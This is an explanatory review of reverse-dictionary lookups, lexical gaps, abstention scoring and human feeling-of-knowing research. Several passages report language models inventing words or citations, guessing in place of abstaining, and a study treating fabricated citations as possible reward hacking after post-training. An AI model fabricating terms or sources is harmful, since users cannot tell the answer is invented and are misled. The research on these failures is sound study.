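# Metacognitive Signals for Abstaining When a Sought Term May Not Exist

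## Finding a word from its description, and how the search can fail

A reverse dictionary is a tool that finds a word from its description. Given "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", for example, it should return *giraffe*. This search is a reverse lookup, and the word that correctly answers it is the target. Users include writers and translators, and *GEAR* (Almeman and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) adds language learners and people with anomic aphasia, a disorder that makes words hard to retrieve.

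Some descriptions fit no established word. Given one, a language model may answer with a wrong word or invent one. To decline instead, it would need a measurable difference between these requests and the ones it can answer. A metacognitive signal is a measurement that carries information about whether the model's own answer will be right. It may be a verbal report, which is the model's statement about its own knowledge or confidence, or a computed signal, which researchers calculate from the model's probabilities, repeated answers or internal activity.

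### From matching definitions to generating words

Early reverse dictionaries used hand-written rules to compare texts. One design from the early 2010s found every word whose definition shared a word with the query, then ranked these candidates by how similar their definitions were to the query. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015) compared vectors instead in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, the source of the giraffe example. They started from word vectors, lists of 500 numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and trained neural networks on about 900,000 pairs of a word and a definition to map each definition close to its word's vector. To answer a new description, the system maps it to a vector and returns the words with the closest vectors.

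A system that searches for the word closest to a description always returns something, unless its designers add a rule for when the closest word is too far away. Hill and colleagues made up the query "a habit that might annoy your spouse", and one of their networks returned *bossiness*, *jealousy*, *annoyance*, *rudeness* and *boorishness*. By contrast, the reverse dictionary on Dictionary.com returned no candidates for over 96% of their test definitions. All of those definitions belonged to real words, so an empty result meant only that the search had failed.

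A language model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one token to the text. It can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. This procedure doesn't check finished words against a list of real words, so the fragments can form a word that nobody uses. The model generates "I don't know" in the same way, so that answer appears only if the model selects its tokens instead of the beginning of some word.

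Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a prompt to turn ordinary language models into reverse dictionaries. They listed a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and its word, then added a new description and an arrow for the model to complete. LLaMA2-13B gave exactly the right word for 74% of 200 descriptions that Hill and colleagues had collected from native speakers. RoBERTa, an older model that other researchers had trained specifically for reverse lookup, scored 43%. In Almeman and Espinosa-Anke's system, a language model proposes candidate words, the program averages their vectors, and the answer is the dictionary entry nearest to that average. Their best version ranked the right word first for 93% of the same descriptions. The system can still return a wrong word, but it cannot return an invented one because its last step searches a dictionary.

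*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models have anything like concepts by asking them to find words from descriptions. "A round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" share almost no wording, so a model that answers *moon* to both must be using more than the wording. LLaMA3-70B answered 79.5% of such queries correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers also included a false example that paired the query's own description with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples about other objects, it shifted to the proper word, which is hard to explain if the model looks descriptions up in a stored table. But a system that can work out answers to new descriptions can also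 produce a word for a description that no word fits.

The accuracy figures do not measure how often this happens, because every test description had a target word. Most of the work by Xu and colleagues uses a list of 1,854 objects chosen partly because they could be named. Hill and colleagues showed each of their 200 descriptions to two other people, and if either failed to recover the word, the writer revised the description.

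### One success and three failures

A lookup can end in four ways. In the simplest, the target word exists and the system produces it, as when "a small very thin pancake" yields *crepe*.

Sometimes the model has the word but does not produce it, which is a naming failure. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The model answered *isolationism* instead of the target, *unilateralism*, in one greedy attempt and in all 20 samples, yet it picked *unilateralism* out of four options in every order tested. A possible human counterpart is the tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling that one knows a word and is about to recall it. A naming failure is always relative to the number of tries, since a word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample has a 12%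 chance (0.9²⁰) of being absent from all 20.

In other lookups the target exists but the model never learned it. New words are the clearest examples, because people keep coining them after a model's training text ends. The Korean *gapbunssa*, meaning a sudden awkward silence, combines one syllable from each of three words. A model trained before the word came into use could offer an older word for silence or invent a blend, but it could not retrieve *gapbunssa*. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested knowledge of Korean neologisms in the easier direction, by giving models the word and asking for a definition. Proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of words from before their training cutoff and 11.1% of later ones.

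A second experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to a lookup. They described a concept for which Korean speakers had coined a word, and the community where the word arose, then withheld the word and let four copies of a model talk. They used only words that the model had been unable to define, and did not tell the copies to coin anything. With the proprietary models, at least two of the four copies settled on a shared name in 68.9% of simulations on average, but the name matched the real word in only 20.5%.

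Finally, the term may not exist. English has no established word for a habit that might annoy your spouse, and *bossiness* is only a related word.

*Isolationism*, a newly coined Korean blend and *bossiness* are all fluent expressions with roughly the right meaning, so a user who doesn't already know the target can't tell from the answer that the search failed. Researchers also have trouble telling the failures apart. Choosing the right word from several options seems to show that a model knows it, but Kim and colleagues found that models chose the right neologism to complete a sentence 85.9% of the time even among words they could not define. Some of that success must come from working out which option fits. A description can also be too vague to have one answer. Someone who describes "sharp spikes" vanishing into the woods may have seen a hedgehog or a porcupine, and Xu and colleagues remark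 that the sensible reply may be to ask how long the spikes were.

### Why it is hard to show that no word exists

No authority approves English words, as The American Scholar's *Is There a Word for That?* points out, and anyone may coin one, as Thomas Jefferson did with *Anglophobia*. Claiming that there is no word for something therefore requires a standard for what counts as a word. Zwicky (2010), in *Do languages get (all) the words they need?*, proposes that it should be a fixed expression of ordinary language with some currency. By this standard English has a word for the armpit but none for the hollow behind the knee. Children have coined *knee pit* several times, but Zwicky excludes it for lack of currency, and excludes *popliteal fossa*, which anatomists have long used, as technical language. That is reasonable for a linguist comparing languages, but either term would help a patient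 describe a pain to a doctor.

The same essay discusses a question word that English seems to lack, which would ask for a position in a series, such as "the 44th". German has *wievielte*, and English speakers have tried *how manyeth* without much success. A reader replied that Wiktionary lists *whatth*, with citations going back to 1884. A model that answered "English has no such word" would be right about common usage but would have missed the Wiktionary entry.

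Linguists call a missing word of this kind a lexical gap. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) defines it as a concept for which a given language has no single word, even if a phrase expresses the concept perfectly well. Other researchers don't count a gap where a conventional phrase exists. Jung and colleagues prefer the single-word definition because it doesn't require them to judge which phrases are conventional. The linguist Cruse, quoted by the language-history blog hellog (2022), limits the term to cases where one might expect a language to have a word, which excludes concepts foreign to the speakers' culture. Kinship terms show that gaps occur even for familiar concepts. Japanese has separate words for an older and a younger brother but no single everyday word for *brother*, while English has *brother* but needs a phrase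 such as "elder brother" to specify relative age.

A word missing from one language may exist in another, or be borrowed later. Japanese has *komorebi* for sunlight filtering through trees, and English borrowed *Schadenfreude*, joy at another's misfortune, from German. A reverse lookup that does not specify a language may therefore have a target even if English has no word for the description. People's claims that a language lacks a word also tend to be unreliable. Language Log's *No word for integrity?*, a reply to someone who thought Bulgarian lacked one, advises betting against such claims whenever they are used to make a point about a society.

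Experimenters need a rule they can apply to thousands of items, so they usually define a nonexistent term as one absent from a large body of text or a fixed vocabulary. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) searched 3.4 billion documents for each term, and they call absence a reasonable proxy for nonexistence. This proxy misses words used only in speech, new words, and spellings that the search did not try. Reverse lookup adds a further difficulty because one cannot search for a word without having it. One search can show that a particular string has no recorded use, but showing that nothing fits a description requires comparing the description with every entry in the vocabulary, and the result holds only for that vocabulary.

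A model that abstains, or declines to give a term, can say either "I cannot name it", which describes its own knowledge, or "there is no such term", which describes the language. For *unilateralism*, or for a Korean word newer than the training data, only the first is true. For a real gap both are true, and the second is more useful because the user can stop searching and write a phrase. Xia and colleagues allowed their models to reply that they did not know the word or that it was on the tip of their tongue. Given these options, Qwen2.5-72B again answered *isolationism*. Both permitted replies amount to "I cannot name it", and every description in the experiment had a target, so the experiment does not show whether a model could correctly say that a term does not exist.

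### Questions that contain the term and questions that do not

Much of the research on whether models admit ignorance uses questions that already contain the term. Jung and Gonen ask "What does 'X' mean?" or "Does the term 'X' actually exist?", where X is a plausible invented term such as *entermolecule chemistry*. The term is in the prompt before the model writes anything, and its unfamiliarity is evidence that it may not exist. In a reverse lookup, every word of the description may be familiar, and no term is present until the model generates one, by which time it has begun to answer.

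A model that answers questions well in one direction, such as from word to description, may still fail in the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) reports experiments in which three standard left-to-right language models were trained further on facts stated in only one direction. They answered well in that direction but failed almost completely when the questions were reversed. The high scores on reverse lookup show that ordinary training does better than this for common words, presumably because the training text often gives these words and their descriptions in both orders.

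One way to combine the two kinds of question is to have the model produce a candidate word and then ask it what the word means. This could expose an invented word. It would help less with a wrong answer like *isolationism*, a real word that a model can define, unless someone also compared the definition with the original description.

The alternative is to look for a warning before the candidate appears. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. Xu and colleagues took the hidden state at the arrow between the description and the answer, and trained probes on it. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict one property from a hidden state, such as whether the object lives under water. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5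 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was about 0.96, so a hidden state for *jellyfish* would nearly always score higher on living under water than one for *butterfly*.

The state can contain properties of the object without containing its name. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for the name itself in three small models, at the last word of "This object is called". When candidates were scored by similarity to the state that follows the name, the correct name beat matched control names. A second method, which inserted the state into another prompt and let the model continue, stayed near chance. Probes need similar caution, because they can pick up information that the model never uses to form its answer.

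## When declining to answer pays off

A warning that an answer may be wrong is useful only with a rule for when to act on it, and the rule depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than 0 when

p > c / (1 + c).

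With no penalty for errors (c = 0), any chance of being right justifies an answer. With c = 1 the chance must exceed 50%, with c = 3 it must exceed 75%, and with c = 9 it must exceed 90%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this rule to work by Chow in 1970. The penalty is small for a crossword solver who can reject a bad suggestion at a glance, but large for a translator who might print an invented term.

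In a reverse lookup, p is the probability e that a term exists multiplied by the probability n that the model names it if it does. If a term certainly exists but the model has only a 30% chance of naming it, p is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the term has a 30% chance of existing and the model would certainly name it if it did. With c = 1, the model should not offer a word in either case.

The best replies still differ, because the reply "there is no such term" can also be right or wrong. If it too scores 1 point when true and loses c when false, it gains points on average when e is below 1/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 25% for c = 3. This reply is always false when the term certainly exists, but when the term has a 30% chance of existing, it is true 70% of the time and worth giving at c = 1. A signal that predicts only whether the model's word will be right gives p, which is not enough to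 choose between the replies.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 lookups have no matching term. The model would name the correct term for 640 of the other 800 and get 160 wrong. A signal makes it abstain on some lookups in each of these three groups.

| | No term exists | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 200 | 640 | 160 | 1,000 |
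| Model abstains | 140 | 64 | 64 | 268 |
| Model answers | 60 | 576 | 96 | 732 |

Without the signal, the model gives 640 right answers and 360 wrong ones, since any word it offers is wrong when no term exists. With the signal, it gives 576 right answers and 156 wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses c points, the scores are 640 − 360c without the signal and 576 − 156c with it. The signal loses 64 right answers but prevents 204 wrong ones, so it raises the score when 204c exceeds 64, which happens when c is above about 0.31. At c = 1, the scores are 280 without the signal and 420 with it.

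The threshold rule gives the same figure. If the model had answered the 268 lookups on which it abstained, it would have been right on 64 of them, or 24%, which is the threshold for a penalty of 0.31. The model is right on 79% of the lookups it still answers, which is the threshold for a penalty of about 3.7. Above that penalty, the signal is no longer good enough, and the model should decline every lookup, including those it now answers.

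Only 140 of the 268 abstentions concern nonexistent terms. If the model answered "there is no such term" each time it abstained, it would be wrong in the other 128 cases. In 64 of these it over-abstained, meaning it declined when it would have produced the right word. "I cannot name it" is the safer reply because it is true in 204 of the 268 cases. Under the scoring above, claiming nonexistence every time would earn 140 − 128c points, which is better than a plain abstention only when c is below about 1.1.

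These results depend heavily on the share of lookups that have no term. Only that share changes in the next table. The model still names 80% of existing terms. It still abstains on 70% of lookups with no term, 10% of lookups it would get right, and 40% of lookups where it would miss an existing term.

| Lookups with no term | Abstentions per 1,000 | Abstentions where no term exists | Signal pays when c exceeds |
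|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 187 | 19% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 268 | 52% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 430 | 81% | 0.10 |

On a test with equal numbers of real and nonexistent terms, the system's claim that "there is no such term" would be true in four abstentions out of five. The same claim would be false four times out of five if only one user in twenty asked for a word that does not exist. In the reverse-dictionary tests of Hill and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, every description has a target, so the claim would always be false. This signal would then be worth using only if a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good.

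### Why training produces some wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models often guess, even when declining can be the better choice, because early training makes some errors unavoidable and the usual tests then reward guessing. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI wrote it with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. A later version appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, and Georgia Tech published a notice of it under the same title.

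The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume the most favourable case, a training text with no errors in it. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and then imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model "takes" the quiz by a fixed rule, under which a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Their theorem relates the rate at which the model generates errors to the rate at which this rule misclassifies quiz items:

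generation error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff with the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining should make it small, because if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would improve its fit to the data.

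The bound comes from counting two kinds of quiz mistake. When the rule accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. When the rule rejects valid text, that text falls below the cutoff, where the model's total probability is within δ of the training distribution's. Valid texts below the cutoff can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest must fall on errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake concerns half of the quiz.

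For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues obtain a more concrete bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and only one way to write it. "I don't know" is also a valid response. Let s be the singleton rate, the fraction of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With probability of at least 99%,

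error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Roughly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, correction terms lower this minimum to about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

Words fit these assumptions imperfectly. A rare word with an opaque root, seen once with its definition, is much like a birthday, but a model could partly work out *unilateralism* from its familiar parts. The singleton bound also assumes that every question has an answer, so it doesn't cover descriptions that no word fits. The general theorem can cover them if "there is no such term" counts as the valid response. But the theorem assumes that the training examples contain valid replies to the same kinds of prompt that users will send. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect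 more errors when it doesn't hold.

Invented answers are still not inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program makes no such errors if it answers only from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It avoids them by fitting ordinary text less closely than pretraining aims to. Post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant, changes its behaviour further, so the second part of the explanation has to show why models still guess afterwards.

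### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models score accuracy, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In this case (c = 0), abstaining never helps, whatever the model's chance of being right. In the worked example, using the signal to abstain cuts wrong answers by more than half, but accuracy falls from 64% to 57.6% and the system drops in the ranking. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details. Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

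OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It claims that developers who optimise models for evaluation scores end up favouring models that guess.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the test's instructions, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the threshold rule by deriving the penalty from the target confidence. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the 2025 text misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. The 2026 version, as Moon describes it, gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leads to the same decisions.

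Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to penalise wrong answers, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. They also want the penalty stated openly. If it is hidden, its size determines whether a model that often abstains outscores one that guesses more. A model told the penalty could adjust how often it answers and do well whatever the penalty is.

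### Objections

The most radical objection is that models have no usable uncertainty for incentives to act on. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer, the standard design for language models, only continues patterns in text and has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks a fact. On their view, an abstention is also a learned pattern, and only an external check can make it reliable. They support this with a program that checks each proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails. They report that the program prevented all false answers.

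That experiment shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't show that signals from the model can't, and Moon's results are evidence that they can. He asked 12 versions of small open models whether their own answers were correct, and converted the probabilities of their replies into estimated chances of being right. When the models had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. When Moon kept only answers with an estimated chance above 50%, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. But he had tuned the conversion on the same set of questions. When he tuned it on one set and applied it to a harder one with a 75% threshold, the result was worse than abstaining on every question.

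In practice, models often fail to adjust to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and saw almost no change in how often models from 2025 abstained. When they applied the threshold rule themselves, using each model's reported confidence, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more. Declining every question would have scored 0, so much of the gain may come simply from answering less. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time under penalties of up to 100. Abstention did rise when they built the penalty into the training of smaller models.

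A model that abstains often may still not be following the rule. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, average abstention rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. The four leading models in the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a policy of never answering. The proposal is meant to change what developers train for, so these findings don't refute it, but they do mean that stating a penalty in the instructions can't replace that training. All of these experiments used questions that have answers, so they don't show how a stated penalty would affect lookups where no term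 exists.

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of fabrication, but they do not separate the two experimentally. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so with 900 requests for sources, a third of which had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models fresh from pretraining to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the pretrained-only models. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, but Naboulsi notes that a model trained to follow instructions might also produce citations simply because the user asked for them. His prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also failed. An experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to settle the question.

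The proposal has a further limitation for reverse lookup. It scores answers as right, wrong or "I don't know", a scheme Kalai and colleagues admit is incomplete. If a grader files "there is no such term" under "I don't know", a model gets no extra credit for correctly identifying a lexical gap and no penalty for denying that the word *unilateralism* exists. To score "there is no such term" separately from "I don't know", a test needs an answer key that records whether each description has a term.

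## How well people judge whether they know a word they cannot recall

People who cannot recall a word can often tell whether they would recognise it. Psychologists call this judgement a feeling of knowing. In reverse lookup, it might help distinguish someone who knows a word but cannot recall it from someone who does not know it. The classic experiments use only questions that have answers, so they test this distinction but not whether people can tell that no word exists.

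### The first experiments

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard three-step procedure. People first try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they predict whether they would recognise it. Finally, they take a multiple-choice test. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the example "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?", with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as options. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the predictions relatively accurate. He thought such a signal would help people decide when to keep searching memory and when to stop.

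A year later, Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, had 56 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates do what amounts to a reverse lookup. They read out definitions of 49 rare words, such as *apse*, *nepotism* and *sampan*, which they expected the students would probably recognise but might not be able to recall. Students who knew the word at once, or didn't know it, waited. Those in a tip-of-the-tongue state guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any similar words that came to mind. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they were looking for.

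The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them, they either accepted the word read out or recalled a different word they had been looking for. They guessed the first letter correctly in 57% of these cases. For *sampan*, a flat-bottomed boat, they listed *Saipan*, *Siam* and *sarong* as similar in sound, and *barge*, *houseboat* and *junk* as similar in meaning. Overall, the similar-sounding words shared the target's first letter 49% of the time and its number of syllables 48% of the time, against 8% and 20% for words similar in meaning. The experimenters had edited the definitions to remove any word that closely resembled the target, so the students must have remembered something about its sound.

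In the other 127 cases, 35% of the total, the student rejected the word read out and never found another. Some of these students may have been seeking a different real word. Others may have had an illusory tip-of-the-tongue state, in which there is no word to retrieve. Brown and McNeill could not score the guesses in these cases, so the 57% covers only cases in which the student eventually identified a target. A person relying on the feeling during a search does not yet know whether they will find one.

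The experiment also lacked a comparison with people who could not recall the word and had no tip-of-the-tongue feeling. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* (Koriat and Lieblich, 1974) included this comparison, again with 56 people. Some who said they didn't know the word could still identify parts of it. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) reports that the tip-of-the-tongue group did better, but also describes newer work by Huebert and colleagues suggesting that this advantage may come from guessing more often.

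People can produce more correct first letters in tip-of-the-tongue states simply because they guess more often. Suppose they guess a first letter in 60 of 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and in 20 of 100 other failures, and half of the guesses are right in both groups. They then have the right letter in 30% of the tip-of-the-tongue states and only 10% of the other failures. Huebert and colleagues found this pattern of more guesses but equal reliability when they counted correct fragments as a share of the fragments people offered. Brown and McNeill required a first-letter guess in every tip-of-the-tongue state, so guessing more often cannot explain why 57% of their first letters were correct. But they had no comparison group of other failures, so nobody knows how much more accurate the guesses were because of the tip-of-the-tongue feeling.

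### Measuring the accuracy of a feeling

Researchers usually measure how well the feeling predicts recognition with the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. Take every pair of items in which the person later recognised one and missed the other. The pair is concordant if the recognised item had the higher feeling of knowing, and discordant if it had the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

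gamma = (C − D)/(C + D).

A value of 1 means the feeling always ranks the items correctly, 0 means it carries no information about their order, and −1 means it always ranks them in reverse.

Suppose a person has a high feeling of knowing for 10 items and recognises 6 of them, and a low feeling of knowing for another 10 and recognises 3. Pairing each of the 6 recognised high-feeling items with each of the 7 missed low-feeling items gives 42 concordant pairs. Pairing each of the 3 recognised low-feeling items with each of the 4 missed high-feeling items gives 12 discordant pairs. Gamma is therefore (42 − 12)/(42 + 12), or about 0.56.

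Gamma can overstate how well the feeling predicts recognition, because it leaves out ties. In the example, both items have the same rating in 45 of the 99 possible pairs. AUC, which counts each tie as half a success, is only 0.65 for the same data. Gamma also measures only order. The person recognises 60% of the high group and 30% of the low group, so someone who needed to be 75% sure should decline to answer for both groups, however well the feeling separates them.

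Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, reviewed eight measures and recommended gamma, partly because he thought it did not depend on how much a person knew. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found that it does in multiple-choice tests. When someone correctly feels that they don't know an answer but guesses it by luck, the test counts the item as recognised despite its low rating. People who know less guess more, so their judgements look worse than they are.

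People's sense of whether they know an answer they cannot recall is usually better than chance but far from perfect. Nelson, Gerler and Narens had 32 students rank the questions they had missed by how likely they were to recognise the answers. The rank correlation (gamma) between these predictions and actual recognition averaged 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.43). Because students can also do well on a multiple-choice test by ruling out wrong options, the researchers added a second test that flashed the answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they felt they knew (gamma −0.16), which suggests that the feeling reflects a little knowledge of the answer itself.

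### Where the feeling comes from

Three competing accounts of the feeling of knowing have different implications for when to trust it. In Hart's direct-access account, a monitor detects whether the target is in memory, even when retrieval fails. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists a file without opening it. Reder and Ritter, and Metcalfe and colleagues, proposed instead that the feeling reflects how familiar the question seems. In Koriat's accessibility account, people try to retrieve the target and judge by how much comes to mind and how easily, but they cannot directly check whether it is correct.

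| Account | A more familiar question | Wrong fragments of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | No effect on the feeling | No effect |
| Question familiarity | Strengthens the feeling | No effect |
| Accessibility | Strengthens it if more comes to mind | Strengthen the feeling |

An experiment by Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the effects of the cue and the target on the feeling of knowing. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016) describes how people rated the pleasantness of some words before a memory test on cue-target pairs. Having already seen the cue strengthened the feeling of knowing, but having already seen the target did not. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* (Chua and Solinger, 2015) adds that seeing the target beforehand did improve test performance. If the feeling of knowing came from detecting the target in memory, seeing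 the target beforehand should have strengthened it, and seeing the cue should not have.

Koriat tested accessibility with material that people could recall in pieces. He showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After naming colours for 18 seconds, they reported as many letters as they could, rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it from eight options. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing.

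The average rating rose from 18 when students reported no letters to 88 when they reported four. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters also had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition was lower in 15 of 19. In two trials, the student reported four wrong letters, and the average rating was 90. In both cases, the student had recalled the whole string from the previous trial.

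The ratings still predicted recognition well, with a gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the reported letters were correct. (This figure also covers strings that students recalled in full, which most studies leave out.) On Koriat's account, a feeling of knowing is accurate only when most of what comes to mind is right. Koriat (1995) tested this with general-knowledge questions. The feeling predicted recognition for questions that drew mostly correct answers, but the correlation was zero or negative for questions that drew mostly wrong ones.

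Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, challenged part of this account. In Koriat's experiment, students rated their feeling of knowing after listing letters, so they might have based the rating on how many they had listed. Norman and colleagues asked for the rating first, then for up to six pieces of related knowledge of any kind. For a question about the lead actor in the series *Frasier*, "balding" counted as correct. They analysed 25 students and 63 questions, leaving out the questions each student had answered correctly.

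The feeling was stronger when students had one wrong piece of knowledge than when they had none. More wrong pieces did not strengthen it further, but more correct pieces did. This suggests that the feeling is somewhat sensitive to whether the information is right, which the simplest form of Koriat's model does not allow for. On the same scale as AUC, the feeling's accuracy was 0.59 when students had some correct partial knowledge and 0.51, no better than guessing, when they had none.

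Students' sense of what they knew scored only 0.55 overall, but guessing explains part of that low score. They chose the right option 33.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, about two-thirds of their correct choices were luck, and even a perfect sense of what they knew would have scored only about 0.67.

Hanczakowski and colleagues showed that something irrelevant to the answer can also affect the feeling of knowing. People studied pairs of words printed over photographs, then later saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. When they failed, they rated their chance of recognising it. In the first experiment, with 42 students, the average rating was 30.5 with a new photograph behind the word, 35.4 with one from another pair and 38.7 with the original. None of the gammas, which measure how well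 the ratings predicted recognition, was reliably above zero.

Accessibility could explain the higher ratings, because a photograph from another pair might have brought that pair's word to mind. The second experiment, with 52 students, therefore added photographs that people had seen earlier without any words. These raised the average rating from 36.3 with new photographs to 45.0, while recognition was almost the same, at 40% and 39%. People also searched longer before giving up, for an average of 5.9 seconds instead of 5.3. The ratings were more accurate this time, probably because the recognition test showed the first word and photograph again. However, gamma still ranged only from 0.13 to 0.23, with no reliable difference between kinds of photograph.

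Familiarity with the setting made people more hopeful but their judgements no more accurate. Hanczakowski and colleagues suggest that people mistake the familiarity of the photograph for familiarity with the question. They conclude that any information from memory can strengthen the feeling of knowing, whether it concerns the question, the answer or the surroundings.

Most of the evidence suggests that feelings of knowing depend on both the familiarity of the question and how much of the answer is accessible. Chua and Solinger tracked the eyes of 66 people who had studied faces paired with scenes. At the test, people saw a scene, rated their chance of recognising its face, and then chose among three faces. They gave higher ratings when they took in the scene more fluently, as familiarity predicts. After higher ratings, they also looked at the correct face sooner and for longer, as one would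 expect if they had partial access to the target. These correlations don't show what caused the feeling. People's confidence ratings after choosing a face were more accurate than their earlier feelings of knowing, presumably because they then had a candidate to judge.

### Why a known word fails to come

These accounts explain why a missing word feels known, but not why the person can't recall it. In the transmission-deficit model, which Burke and colleagues published in 1991, recall fails because the connections between a word's meaning and its sounds are weak. A definition of *sampan* activates the word's meaning, which should then activate its sounds. If the connections are too weak, only some of the sounds become active enough to use, and the person may get only an initial *s* or a sense that the word has two syllables. According to the model, these connections weaken with age. This fits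 Cleary and Schwartz's report that people in their eighties have four to five times as many tip-of-the-tongue states a week as people in their twenties.

The model also explains why hearing the first sound helps. Repeating the definition only reactivates the meaning, which the person already has. Hearing "sa-" directly activates the start of the word, and this adds to the weak activation from the meaning until the whole word becomes available. The cue also rules out rivals such as *barge* and *junk*. It should help far less if the person never learned *sampan*, so it can help distinguish a naming failure from ignorance. Researchers have tried similar first-letter cues on language models. In an ordinary lookup, though, someone would have to know the answer already to supply the cue.

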